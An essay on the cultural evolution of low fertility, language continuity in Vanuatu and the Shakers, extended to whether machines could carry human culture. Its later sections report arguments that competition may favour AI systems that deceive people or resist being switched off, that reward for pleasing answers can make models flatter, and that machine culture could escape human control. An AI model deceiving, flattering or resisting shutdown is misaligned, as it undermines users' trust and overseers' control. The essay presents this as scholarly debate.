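In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran and colleagues compared 22 Polish communities with the same ethnic and cultural background and similar levels of economic modernisation. Fertility declined faster where other people in the community were better educated, and neither individuals' own characteristics nor differences in modernisation accounted for the effect. We should expect this if people copy those around them. But Colleran warned in a later review that such effects are hard to interpret, since neighbours may behave alike because they copy one another or because they all respond to an unmeasured local condition.

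The Amish and the Hutterites, two Anabaptist groups in North America, are fairly wealthy but still have large families. Richerson and Boyd attribute this to Anabaptist customs that block the kind of cultural evolution that lowers fertility elsewhere. Their example suggests that wealth alone doesn't reduce fertility, but these groups differ from their neighbours in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters.

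Mathematical models show that the mechanism could work under less artificial conditions than in the worked example. In Ihara and Feldman's model, reviewed by Colleran, parents are slightly inclined to pass on a taste for education, and a better-educated population learns more from teachers. The small-family norm then spreads faster than it could through parents alone. Kendal and colleagues added conformity to an existing norm of large families and found that the small-family norm could still spread against strong natural selection if people learned enough from their peers and conformity was weak. Borenstein and colleagues modelled several connected groups and found that the norm could reach less-educated groups through their neighbours. Real fertility declines have followed a similar path, starting among educated people and then reaching neighbouring groups at lower levels of development.

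These models mostly assume that high-status people already have fewer children, which is a large part of what needs explaining. Richerson and Boyd attribute this to competition for posts, but Colleran recommends asking separately how low fertility starts, spreads and lasts, because the causes may differ. She also criticises models that treat contraceptive use as a sign that people want few children. In sub-Saharan Africa, users often have more children than non-users.

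The main rival explanation is based on how much parents invest in each child. Kaplan and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that when all wealth was food, bearing children and feeding them drew on the same supply of energy. Parents who adjusted their fertility to how much food each child needed would then leave about as many descendants as they could. Money, land and other wealth outside the body largely broke this link. Modern labour markets reward skill, so parents can keep spending on a child's education with no obvious stopping point, and they have fewer children than would maximise their descendants. On this account, birth rates fall because an evolved psychology is operating in conditions it did not evolve for, and the main role of copying is to help parents learn what an education is worth.

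Some researchers have suggested that small families might increase genetic fitness, because a few well-provided children could start a more successful lineage. If so, fertility decline would not be a case of culture working against genes. But smaller families would eventually have to leave more descendants than larger ones, and Colleran reports that nobody has found evidence of this. Researchers who modelled the idea also found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which low-fertility lineages outcompeted high-fertility ones.

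Others point to the fall in infant deaths. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* reports that infant mortality and fertility have fallen closely together worldwide since 1960, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). But any two quantities that fall steadily for sixty years will fit each other closely, whether or not they are connected. Lower mortality is a good explanation of why parents need fewer births to end up with the same number of living children, but it doesn't explain why they end up with fewer living children, which is what matters for genetic fitness.

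Newson and colleagues offer a second cultural explanation, one that doesn't depend on prestige. They suggest that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage non-relatives. Work, school and migration bring people into contact with more non-relatives, so they hear less of this encouragement, and norms gradually change. Colleran objects that relatives' effects on fertility vary widely and that families often disagree about who should have children and when.

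These explanations are hard to separate because many of them predict the same behaviour. A couple who have two children, like their successful neighbours, may be imitating them or may have worked out for themselves that small families do well. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* combines several causes. In its first phase, which it attributes to population pressure, the birth rate multiplied by life expectancy stays roughly constant. In the second phase, the birth rate falls more steeply, by nearly two-thirds for every 17 years added to life expectancy, as parents have fewer children and educate them more. Cultural transmission moves a society from the first phase to the second.

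Good evidence shows that people can act against their genetic interests for several generations, but the evidence that they do so because they copy one another is weaker. If Kaplan and colleagues are right, culture is much less independent of genes than the birth figures suggest.

### Two restraints on culture

The decline might be temporary, whatever caused it. In the early 1980s Charles Lumsden and the biologist Edward O. Wilson argued that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash", because culture could never undermine the genes that make cultural learning possible. El Mouden and colleagues used the Price equation to reach a similar conclusion. They agree with Richerson and Boyd that cultural and genetic fitness can diverge, but they deny that culture can become fully autonomous. Jason Collins explains their two reasons in *The interplay of genetic and cultural evolution*.

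One is that evolved minds change the culture they pass on. People who eat something poisonous feel sick, so a fashion for eating it would have to overcome nausea in every new follower. In the Price equation, this effect is part of the transmission term, which can outweigh selection, as it did in Nettle's simulation of singers.

Collins doubts that this protects people from cultural pressures their ancestors never met. Nausea evolved because our ancestors ate poisons, but they never had to choose between a third child and a promotion. Many evolutionary psychologists think that evolution gave people strong desires for sex and status rather than a desire for a particular number of children. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and the desire for status may even favour smaller families. Evolved minds may therefore resist a small-family norm only weakly.

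The other restraint is that selection on genes changes how people learn. El Mouden and colleagues imagine a population in which the most influential people leave few children. A mutation then makes its carriers pay more attention to a cultural trait associated with having more children. The carriers leave more descendants, so the mutation spreads, and influence and reproduction gradually become correlated again. In the long run the two should match perfectly, except for cultural traits that don't affect genetic fitness.

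Genetic resistance to the small-family norm could take centuries to spread. In the worked example, people have 0.89 children per adult once the norm has levelled off. Suppose one person in a thousand has a mutation that makes them copy only their parents on family size, and that these carriers all come from families that favour large families and always pass the mutation on. They would have 1.2 children each, so the ratio of carriers to everyone else would grow by a factor of about 1.36 per generation. Carriers would become half the population after about 23 generations, or roughly six centuries. A real tendency like this would probably depend on many genes and pass less reliably from parent to child, so it would spread more slowly.

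Collins gives fertility in rich countries as an example of a system far from its genetic equilibrium. He adds that the equilibrium may never be exact, because evolution can only favour learning mechanisms that have arisen.

High fertility could also return without any genetic change. Colleran describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which 80 per cent of people initially prefer small families. If children reliably take their preferences from their parents, large families eventually dominate, because they produce more of the next generation. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles keep appearing that draw children away from their parents' preferences. Culture can therefore keep fertility low for a long time, but only if people from larger families keep adopting the preference for smaller ones.

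### Is culture replacing genes?

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) reviewed cases in which genes and culture affect each other and concluded that culture usually determines the outcome. They think it is wrong to describe genes as holding culture on a leash. Their most important hypothesis is that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance.

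Waring and Wood found some evidence that genes limit culture. The best evidence is that early stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because their makers inherited too little capacity for learning. But that limit did not last. Models suggest that human brains tripled in size partly because a larger brain could store more useful culture, which would mean that culture drove genetic change. More recently, medicine has begun to solve problems before natural selection can act on them, which Waring and Wood call cultural pre-emption. Caesarean sections save women and babies who would once have died, and so slightly increase the chance that daughters born this way will need one themselves.

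In the preprint *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood divide the process into stages. First, genes evolve that make culture possible. Then genes and culture reinforce each other, as milk drinking and lactase persistence did. In the last stage, culture solves most problems before genes can respond. Waring and Wood believe that humans have recently entered this stage and that the leash accurately described only the first. Kasser and colleagues find their classification of the cases useful, but note that it sorts the interactions by what affects what and focuses less on the mechanisms.

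To compare the speeds of genetic and cultural change, they adapt a formula from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S ÷ G

ΔZ is the rate at which the average trait changes. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from inherited differences, whether genetic or cultural. S, the selection differential, is normally the difference between the trait's average among those who pass it on and its average in the whole population. G is the generation time, which is the time between the birth of parents and the birth of their children for genes, and between learning something and passing it on for culture.

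Suppose a village's pots hold 2 litres on average, but apprentices choose teachers whose pots average 2.5 litres, so S is 0.5 litres. If h² is 0.4, the average rises by 0.2 litres in one cultural generation. If apprentices begin to teach after two years, the average rises by 0.1 litres a year. A genetic trait with the same h² and S, and a generation of 25 years, would change by only 0.008 units a year.

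Waring and Wood argue that culture can have an advantage in all three quantities. Teachers correct mistakes, which can raise heritability even though new cultural variants appear often. Learners with many teachers might have a lower S, but they can compensate by choosing the best teachers. The difference is clearest in G, because people can pass on news within seconds.

But a culture can change fast without being independent of genes. The formula has no separate term for systematic changes that learners make, so it leaves out the first restraint El Mouden and colleagues describe. If every apprentice made smaller pots because large ones were tiring to make, the average size might fall even though the formula predicted a rise.

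Pre-emption, in which culture takes over a task from genes, can still serve reproduction. A Caesarean helps a woman survive and have children, and a surrogate mother usually carries a child genetically related to the couple who commissioned it. Low fertility is better evidence that culture can run independently of genes. Waring and Wood mention it, but most of the support for their theory comes from cases in which culture and genes favour the same outcome.

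El Mouden and colleagues could be right about where selection would eventually lead, and Waring and Wood could also be right that humans will never reach that point. A genetic response that takes six centuries will not catch up with a culture that changes every few decades, though it could if the pressure on fertility stayed the same while everything else changed.

Waring and Wood made their case in *BioScience* in 2025. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Wood says that cultural evolution "eats genetic evolution for breakfast", but he and Waring also warn against treating the change as progress or as inevitable. In the preprint, they acknowledge that genes still have an overwhelmingly large role in human traits and that the transition is far from complete.

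Even a complete transition would not produce a purely cultural line of descent. Waring and Wood imagine societies that evolve mainly through culture, in which genes become blueprints for human bodies under cultural control. Those societies would still consist of people and depend on them to have children.

### When the learners are machines

El Mouden and colleagues wrote about people, so applying their restraints to machines is an inference. A language model has no stomach, parents or children. It does have inductive biases, which are tendencies to draw some conclusions more readily than others, but these come from its design and training rather than from natural selection.

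Evolved minds still affect a model indirectly, through the people who write its training text, rate its answers and decide whether to keep using it. If a model advises someone not to eat rotten meat, that is probably because humans dislike being sick and have often written about it. But like everything else the model learned, this advice came from training, so later training could remove it. A person who learned from a bad book that rotten meat is healthy would still vomit after eating it, and would then have a reason to doubt the book. A model would need other text, a human correction or a test of the results to discover the mistake.

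This restraint therefore probably weakens as people write less of the text and make fewer of the choices. Experiments on chains of models could measure how much it weakens.

Selection on genes has no direct counterpart in a model, but developers revise how models learn. They try different training methods, keep the models that do well and build on them. This can happen within months, whereas human genes respond over centuries. Genetic selection pulls human culture back towards having children, because people who have none pass on no genes. Developers and their customers instead select models for whatever they value, which may be accuracy, low cost or pleasant conversation. A model can have all these qualities and still encourage its users not to have children.

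Machines could also affect human fertility by becoming teachers. In Richerson and Boyd's account, most people in influential posts favour small families because children would have made the posts harder to get. That reason wouldn't apply to machines, and what they taught about families would depend on their training. In the worked example, with t at 0.4, the small-family norm spreads if more than 65 per cent of teachers hold it. The share among machine teachers could be above or below that threshold, and a developer could move it across with a single update. Genetic selection would still favour people who ignored harmful advice, but it would have to keep pace with teachers that change every year.

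### Culture without human carriers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems stay in line with human interests only while they depend on people, and they apply this argument to culture. When only people could carry on a practice, one that destroyed its followers would soon die out. AI can now write, compose and recommend, and can also serve as an audience, a companion or a teacher. As AI systems take over more of these roles, ideas could spread because they suit machines, or because machines produce them in huge quantities, whether or not they are good for people. Culture might also change too quickly for people to learn which new ideas are harmful.

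Falling birth rates show that culture's reliance on human carriers never fully protected genetic fitness. The habit of having fewer children has spread for 200 years, even though people who adopt it leave fewer descendants. But a couple with one child and two interesting jobs may be quite happy with their choice. They have lost genetic fitness, which they probably never wanted, and gained things they did want. Culture can therefore lower people's genetic fitness while still serving their own interests.

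Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing the second kind of control. The fertility case gives them only limited support, because the people who adopt the norm can still judge whether it makes their lives better. People may never make that judgement about an idea that passes from one machine to another. But culture doesn't become harmful merely because machines carry it. A library catalogue that programs maintain for other programs may still be useful to readers. Much depends on whether people can notice a bad result and change the system that produced it.

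### Natural selection or domestication

Selection among AI systems might shape the learners if genes no longer do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for evolution by natural selection, because AI systems vary, later systems keep features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will tend to adopt the systems that give them an advantage, even if those systems deceive people or are hard to switch off. Hendrycks expects this selection to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has selfish feelings. He thinks people can resist this through the goals they give AI systems, limits on what the systems may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

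The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* (2025) that AI development is much more like domestication. They accept that AI development may meet a minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it. People were unlikely to breed wolves that frightened them, and dogs are far more docile than their wolf ancestors. Developers can likewise favour obedience and harmlessness, and even a fiercely competitive market may reward these traits, because customers want products that follow their instructions.

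Hendrycks knows that developers choose which systems to build, and Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral, by which they mean reproducing and competing without human supervision. The two sides disagree about how much freedom competition leaves developers. A developer who rejects a profitable but deceptive system may lose customers to one who accepts it. But if buyers can detect the deception, the developer who accepted the system may be the one who loses customers.

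People who domesticate an animal control its breeding, but they may still get results they wouldn't have chosen if they had understood them earlier. Breeders can select only for traits they notice, and they don't always choose what is good for the animal or for anyone else. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a developer who rewards answers that users like may unintentionally train a model to flatter them.

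Breeding machines also requires people. If birth rates fell until no people were left, and machines went on making new machines, even the most docile ones would be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because nobody would be there to supervise them.

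## Vanuatu and the Shakers: culture passed on without genetic descent

No culture has yet continued without human births, so nobody can directly check whether machines could carry one on. But cultures have sometimes passed to people who were not genetic descendants of their previous holders. In Vanuatu, a Pacific archipelago, the ancestry of later arrivals largely replaced that of the first settlers, but the islanders kept speaking languages from the family those settlers had probably brought. The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, gave up having children and have lasted for more than 250 years by recruiting people born outside the sect.

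### The first people in Vanuatu

Vanuatu has over 80 islands and about 138 languages, more per head than anywhere else on Earth. All the languages belong to the Austronesian family. Colleran and Powell, in *Language continuity despite a major population turnover in Vanuatu, Remote Oceania*, trace the family's spread to farmers who began to leave Taiwan about 5,500 years ago. The farmers' descendants sailed past New Guinea and nearby islands, where other people had lived for 50,000 years or more, and about 3,000 years ago became the first humans to reach Vanuatu. Archaeologists recognise them by a style of pottery called Lapita.

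Geneticists use "Papuan" for the ancestry of the older populations around New Guinea, whatever language their members speak. People in Vanuatu today have mostly Papuan ancestry, and *An Ancient DNA Pacific Journey* (Spriggs and Reich, 2020) describes two theories of how that happened. In the first, the voyagers had children with Papuans on the way, so the first settlers already had mixed ancestry. In the second, the voyagers arrived almost unmixed and Papuan migrants followed. Many geneticists preferred the first theory because every indigenous group they studied in the region had substantial Papuan ancestry. But DNA from living people gave clearer evidence that the two populations had mixed than of when they mixed.

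DNA from old bones could settle the matter, but it preserves badly in the tropics. Archaeologists had excavated the remains of just over 100 people from a Lapita cemetery at Teouma, on the island of Efate, and three university laboratories failed to get reliable DNA from them. Skoglund and colleagues (2016), in *Genomic insights into the peopling of the Southwest Pacific*, succeeded by using the petrous bone, a dense part of the skull around the inner ear. They obtained DNA from three people who lived in Vanuatu roughly 3,100 to 2,700 years ago and one who lived in Tonga a few centuries later, and compared it with DNA from 778 living East Asians and Oceanians. The three people from Vanuatu had at most 11 per cent Papuan ancestry, and possibly none. Present-day groups in the region have about 25 to 90 per cent.

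Four people is a small sample, and the three from Teouma might have been unusual. That is less likely because the fourth, from Tonga, some 2,000 kilometres away, had the same kind of ancestry. Later finds are consistent with this. *Papuan Admixture Predated the Settlement of Palau* (2026) reports about 96 to 100 per cent East Asian ancestry for all the Lapita individuals whose DNA researchers have analysed, who come from three sites in two archipelagos.

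### The replacement

Lipson, Skoglund and colleagues (2018), in *Population Turnover in Remote Oceania Shortly after Initial Settlement*, followed central Vanuatu through time. They analysed 14 ancient people from the islands of Efate and Epi and 185 living people from 18 islands. To estimate each person's ancestry, they measured how many genetic variants the person shared with peoples of Taiwan and the Philippines, who are related to the first settlers, and how many with New Guinea highlanders. These are the shares of ancestry of the first settlers' type:

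| When they lived | Where | People | First-settler ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,900 years ago | Teouma, Efate | 4 | About 98% |
| About 2,300 years ago | Taplins, Efate | 1 | About 4% |
| About 1,300 to 150 years ago | Efate and Epi | 9 | 8–26% |
| Today | 18 islands | 185 | 9–38%, mostly 12–20% |

The man from the Taplins rock shelter may not have descended from Vanuatu's first settlers. He shared 4 per cent of his ancestry with them, but he could have inherited it from ancestors on New Britain, an island in the Bismarck Archipelago off New Guinea, where the Baining people have about 5 per cent today. Lipson and colleagues traced the Papuan ancestry in Vanuatu to the Bismarck Archipelago, even though the Solomon Islands are closer.

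People who died later had more settler ancestry than he did, so his people must have mixed with others who still had it. Chromosomes break and rejoin in every generation, so the stretches of DNA inherited from each side get shorter over time, and their length can be used to date the mixing. For two men who died on Epi about 1,300 years ago, this method dates the mixing to 18 generations, or about 500 years, before their deaths. If people mixed many times, the date is an average, but it still falls well after the Lapita period.

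The first settlers' line therefore shrank without dying out, or at least a closely related line survived. Some of the 12 to 20 per cent could come from Polynesia. People related to the first settlers had also settled there, and some of their descendants later sailed back west. Lipson and colleagues lacked the statistical power to tell whether this ancestry in later islanders was closer to the settlers of Vanuatu or to those of Tonga.

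### Why the languages stayed Austronesian

In *Language continuity despite population replacement in Remote Oceania*, Posth, Naegele and colleagues (2018) report that newcomers replaced most of Vanuatu's population but not its language. One would expect the newcomers' language to take over too, and the team calls the old language's survival "extremely rare—if not unprecedented". They analysed 19 ancient people, 12 of them from three islands in Vanuatu, and 27 living volunteers. Someone with Papuan ancestry was in Vanuatu by about 2,500 years ago, but the team concluded that the replacement then took at least 1,000 years and many migrations.

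That slow pace is central to their explanation. *Ancient DNA Reveals Genetic Replacement Despite Language Continuity in the South Pacific*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, credits the linguist Robert Blust with the model. In his model, migrants from the Bismarck Archipelago spoke several Papuan languages. They adopted the settlers' Austronesian language because it let them talk both to the settlers and to one another. By the time the next migrants arrived, the earlier ones spoke it too.

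A low rate of immigration can produce such a result. Suppose one parent in 20 in each generation is a newcomer, and newcomers have as many children as everybody else. The settlers' share of the ancestry then falls by a twentieth each generation. After 36 generations, or about 1,000 years, it is 0.95³⁶, or roughly 16 per cent, which is close to the level in Vanuatu today. Yet in every generation, 19 parents out of 20 grew up in the islands and could speak the local language. A child with one newcomer parent gets half its genes from that parent but can learn its language entirely from other people.

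Family arrangements could have had a similar effect. Posth and colleagues found from ancient DNA that Papuan men had children with Austronesian women. If every father had been a newcomer, the settlers' share of ancestry would have halved each generation, to 12.5 per cent after three, while the children could still have learned their mothers' language. But Papuan women must have come too, because mitochondrial DNA passes only from mothers, and most of the lineages that Lipson and colleagues found in the later burials are typical of Papuan populations.

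The slow account fits some islands better than others. Spriggs and Reich point out that people on Malakula, in the north, kept a high share of settler ancestry for hundreds of years longer than people on the other islands. The man from Taplins, on Efate, was almost entirely Papuan, although he lived only a few centuries after the Lapita period ended there. His people might have learned an Austronesian language from the remaining settlers or brought one with them.

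The linguists Naess and Pawley and the geneticist Cox raised that second possibility as an objection to Posth and colleagues. Austronesian speakers had lived in the Bismarck Archipelago before anyone settled Vanuatu, so Papuans in the archipelago could have adopted an Austronesian language before migrating. Colleran and Powell, members of the original team, cite rare features that some Vanuatu languages share only with Papuan languages of New Guinea. They interpret these as traces of contact within Vanuatu, which would mean that migrants changed the local language as they learned it. Contact in the Bismarck Archipelago might have left similar traces.

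The two accounts imply different cultural ancestors. If the migrants learned the language in Vanuatu, modern languages there descend from the first settlers' speech. If they brought it with them, the first settlers' speech may have died out, and the modern languages would be related to it but not descended from it. Either way, people of largely Papuan ancestry speak languages that trace back to Taiwan, so at some point their ancestors learned from people they were hardly related to.

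### What else lasted

The rest of the settlers' culture survived less well than their languages. Lapita pottery and long-distance trade ended, and signs of social rank almost disappear from the archaeological record. Some archaeologists have suggested that newcomers with a different social structure caused these changes. Lapita objects lasted longest on Malakula, where settler ancestry also lasted longest, so these crafts may have followed genetic descent.

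The migrants also seem to have brought customs with them. On some islands people knocked out a pig's upper incisors so that the lower tusks could grow in a full circle. In the Pacific, only Vanuatu and New Britain share this practice. Posth and colleagues found that head binding, penis sheaths and large nose ornaments are also shared almost exclusively by these two places. Archaeologists had no good explanation for the resemblance until the DNA results. Under El Mouden and colleagues' trait-by-trait definition, a farmer on Malakula could therefore have had one set of cultural ancestors for his grammar and another for his pig-keeping customs.

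Some localities changed language again. *Feeling at home in Vanuatu* lists five where people now speak Polynesian languages and have partly Polynesian customs, brought by Polynesians who sailed west within the last thousand years or so. Polynesian languages are also Austronesian, so Vanuatu's languages stayed Austronesian even though these places replaced theirs. Elsewhere the islanders kept their languages but borrowed from the newcomers. In the south they adopted stories of the Polynesian hero Maui and Polynesian words connected with drinking kava.

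Lipson, Spriggs and colleagues (2020), in *Three Phases of Ancient Migration Shaped the Ancestry of Human Populations*, studied this later migration through burials connected with Roi Mata, a chief whose political importance villagers on and around Efate still describe. His burial site dates from about 1600, and some versions of the stories about him suggest strong Polynesian influence. Five people from the burial site and from his traditional village had both Vanuatu and Polynesian ancestry. The stories thus seem to have preserved some accurate information for about four centuries, among descendants of the people they describe.

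The same study found that one source, probably in New Britain, can account for most of the Papuan ancestry in both Vanuatu and Polynesia. That makes a single main migration more plausible than it was in 2018, although many voyages from one place could produce much the same result. *Revisiting ancient DNA insights into the human history of the Pacific Islands* allows for different histories on different islands.

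Whoever taught them, the new speakers learned from people they could talk to. A migrant who used the wrong word for a fish might be given the wrong fish and soon learn of the mistake. Migrants' children had the same kind of ears, voices and memories as settlers' children, so they could learn the language just as well. Colleran and Powell add that ancestry doesn't dictate how people in Vanuatu should identify themselves, and whether a people survives when its language does is a further question.

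### The Shakers

The Christian Century dates the founding of the Shakers to 1747, in Manchester, England. According to Deseret News' *The last Shakers*, their best-known leader, Ann Lee, left England with eight others in 1774 and settled in upstate New York. Their name comes from their neighbours' mockery of their worship, in which they sang, danced and sometimes shook. They built about two dozen communities, mainly between Maine and Kentucky, where they farmed, shared their property and gave up marriage and sex. At their peak in the mid-nineteenth century they numbered 5,000 or 6,000, depending on the source.

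Lee died in 1784, and in 1816 her followers compiled a book of memories of her. Michigan Public's *The Stewards Of A Disappearing Faith* (2016) credits the Shakers with thousands of songs, including "Simple Gifts". They also became known for plain furniture, the flat broom and the spring clothespin. A Shaker who kept the rule of celibacy had a genetic fitness of zero but could have a very high cultural fitness, as Lee did.

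Only one Shaker community is still active, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. It had four members in 2006, three in 2010 and two in 2019. Maine Public's *The number of Shakers in the U.S. rises to 3* (August 2025) reported that a third person had joined a few months earlier. In the Sun Journal, the newest member, Sister April Baxter, describes herself and the others as carriers of a light that earlier Shakers brought forward.

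The usual explanation for the decline is celibacy, but the Shakers were also celibate while they were growing. Celibacy makes a group depend on recruits, and something else has to explain why the recruits stopped coming. Suppose that members stay for 30 years on average. A sect of 6,000 then needs 200 recruits a year to keep its size, and any lasting shortfall will shrink it. (With three members, one recruit a decade is enough.)

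The Shakers once took in many of their recruits as children. Mental Floss' *There Are Now Only Two Living Members of the Shaker Faith* attributes the decline partly to the Shakers no longer taking in orphans. Sister Frances Carr, born in 1927, came to them as an orphan in 1939 and later led the village. *Only Two Shakers Remain in The Entire World*, from the local radio station WCYY, blames 1960s laws that stopped religious groups from adopting, and calls adopted children the sect's main source of members. Such laws may help explain why the Shakers didn't recover, but they came too late to explain most of the decline, because nearly all the villages had already closed.

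Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sabbathday Lake stopped accepting new members in 1961. If so, the ban did not last, because Brother Arnold Hadd joined in 1978 at 21 and Sister June Carpenter converted later at 49. The magazine attributes the shortage of converts more to the demands of celibate communal life, and Commonweal's account of Sunday meetings in 2019 supports this. Between 20 and 40 outsiders usually came, some of whom had been attending for many years, but a visitor remarked that they never convert. They evidently liked the worship, and they could attend without giving up their homes or marriages.

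It is unclear why thousands of people once accepted a life that so few want now. One conjecture is that a farm offering food, company and care in old age was more attractive when these were harder to get elsewhere. Some of what the Shakers made has spread far beyond them. Many people know the tune of "Simple Gifts" without ever having met a Shaker or wanting to become one.

### A celibate order that lasted

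Some celibate Catholic orders have lasted much longer than the Shakers. Bruno of Cologne founded the Carthusians in the French Alps in 1084, and they still have monasteries in several countries. They live in near silence, and their way of life is at least as demanding as the Shakers', so hardship alone doesn't make a celibate community die out.

The difference is probably that most Catholics can have children. Catholicism asks a small minority to be celibate and encourages most other believers to marry and raise their children in the faith. A young man who enters a Carthusian monastery has usually learned the prayers and beliefs already, and only needs to be persuaded to become a monk. The Shakers asked every full member to be celibate, so there were no Shaker families to supply recruits, and an adult who joined had to adopt both the faith and the celibate life.

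One comparison can't prove this, especially since many Catholic orders have also died out. The Church has had far more money, land and political protection than the Shakers, and it could found new monasteries when old ones closed.

The need to replace each generation also limits how far celibacy can spread. Suppose a fraction p of a population is celibate and everyone else forms couples. To keep the population steady, each couple must have 2 ÷ (1 − p) children who survive to adulthood. If 1 per cent are celibate, that is 2.02 children, barely more than the 2 needed without celibacy. If half are celibate it is 4, and if 90 per cent are it is 20. If the Shakers had converted the whole world and everyone had kept the rule, humanity would have died out within about a lifetime.

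### Could manufacture replace birth?

The Shakers and the Carthusians have kept their cultures going without having children, by recruiting people who were born into other families and mostly raised by them. If people died out and a line of machines carried on human culture, that culture would continue without any human births. This would be new, and neither Vanuatu nor any monastery provides an example of it.

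The Shakers have almost died out because they relied on converting adults and raising orphans to gain new members. Manufacturing could solve this problem for language models. A factory can produce computers for as long as it has materials and power, and copying a trained model onto another machine takes far less time than raising a child or converting an adult.

But people can have children even when much of their culture collapses. After Lapita pottery and long-distance trade ended, women in Vanuatu kept having children, who learned whatever was left. Similarly, the Shakers could have forgotten how to make a flat broom and still welcomed recruits. Parents need knowledge to raise a baby, but they don't need to know how its body forms. Making computer chips depends entirely on knowledge that specialists pass on, along with mines, power stations and transport. If a line of machines lost an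 essential part of that knowledge and could not rediscover it, there would soon be no new machines to teach.

Recruits also come with minds that the recruiters did not design. They can say no, or leave after a year. The Shakers have lost most of their potential members this way, but as a result their way of life has had to suit at least some people. By contrast, whoever manufactures a learner can build it to accept what it is taught. Today's models still have to suit their customers, but if no people were left, a machine culture could continue indefinitely without needing to appeal to anyone outside it.

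Unlike the learners in Vanuatu and among the Shakers, the machines would also not be human, so they would lack the shared human needs and learning biases that affect which parts of a culture survive repeated relearning.

They could partly meet the other condition, that newcomers learn among people who already practise the culture. A present-day model gets most of its language from text by people who never interact with it, but living people also rate its answers and correct it as they use it. Without people, an older machine could still correct a younger one. It could teach a prayer or the rules of a contract this way if it had understood them itself. If it had misunderstood what the words meant to the people who first used them, the younger machine would learn the mistake, and none of those people would be there to correct it.

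## A language model trained on human text: what it inherits and from whom

An older machine can teach a younger one only what it has acquired itself, so the prospects of a machine culture depend on what people have passed to models. A new model starts as a network of random numbers, and by the time a company releases it, it can write a polite refusal in Portuguese. People could already do that, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the model inherited the ability from them.

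### Copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed a test for copying in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), a chapter about memetics, the theory that culture consists of memes copied from mind to mind. *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), a blog post defending memes, quotes his three conditions. B is a copy of A only if A caused B, B resembles A in the relevant respects, and the process that made B took from A the information that makes B resemble it.

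Sperber gives the example of people redrawing a figure from memory. They do badly with a random scribble but very well with a five-pointed star. He thinks this is because they recognise the star and draw the one they already know. The drawing they saw caused theirs, and the two look alike, but most of the information came from what they already knew. A chain of such drawings could keep the same shape through a hundred people even though nobody had copied it from the person before.

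The blog's author replies that everyone must have copied a star from somebody once. This is a fair point, and it helps locate the copying in a language model. If a user types half a famous line of verse and the model completes it, the user's half works like the star on the page, because it calls up a version the model already had. The model copied the line during pretraining, when it processed many texts that contained it. This copying meets all of Sperber's conditions, because the texts caused the model to produce those words, the words match, and the random numbers the model started with held no information about poetry.

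Grammar is a less obvious case of copying, but a model meets the third condition more clearly than a child does. Sperber points out that children infer the rules of their language with the help of inborn dispositions, so part of what makes a child's grammar like its parents' doesn't come from anything the parents say. A model has much less of this help. The same network could learn Turkish, English or a programming language, depending on the text its developers chose, so nearly all the information that gives a model Turkish grammar must come from Turkish text.

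It is harder to say whose grammar the model copied, because it learned grammar from sentences by a vast number of people. But inheritance doesn't require copying a single original exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that natural selection can work on a trait if offspring tend to resemble their parents in it, and that perfect copying is a special case. A model whose politeness is a blend of thousands of writers' manners can therefore be their cultural descendant without replicating any of them.

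A program can also resemble people without having copied them. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. It rediscovered strategies that people had worked out over centuries, then found better ones. The rediscovered strategies fail Sperber's test because no human player's strategy caused them.

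Something similar could happen in a language model, because developers also train models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. A model that solves an equation by a textbook method may have learned the method from textbooks or discovered it during this training. The surest way to tell would be to train another model on text that omits the method, which would be very expensive for a large model.

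### Matter and parents

A baby gets material as well as information from its parents. The egg and sperm were parts of their bodies, and when a cell copies its DNA, each new double strand contains one strand of the original. In *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, the philosopher James Griesemer (2000) distinguishes several ways the things an organism needs can recur in the next generation. Some persist, like the sun. Others, like the cells of a body, develop from material that is itself reproducing. Still others are constructed, as when a turtle makes its nest from beach sand that need not have been part of another nest. Griesemer reserves "reproduction" for cases of material overlap, where the offspring forms from parts of the parent.

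By this standard, people don't reproduce when they train a model. Developers construct the model as the turtle constructs the nest, and it contains no part of any writer. One reason to care about material overlap is that parts from a living parent already work. A fertilised egg can start dividing with machinery from its mother, but a text does nothing until someone reads it or a company trains a network on it. However, a Shaker who learned a hymn from an older Shaker received none of the teacher's matter either. Griesemer's condition therefore gives no reason to treat models differently from pupils, though it distinguishes both from babies.

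Even in biology, reproduction may not require parent and offspring to share matter. A retrovirus causes its host cell to build new viruses that may contain nothing of the old one, and it would be odd to say that the virus had not reproduced. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from a looser idea of reproduction, in which specific existing individuals play the main part in producing a new individual of broadly the same kind. He uses this idea to distinguish reproduction from growth, the appearance of individuals with no definite parents, and the production of waste and artefacts.

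A newly trained model is a new individual, but far too many people wrote its training text for any of them to count as a specific parent. The model also isn't the same kind of thing as those writers, unless the kind is as broad as "user of Portuguese". It is an artefact, and Godfrey-Smith's definition is meant to exclude artefacts.

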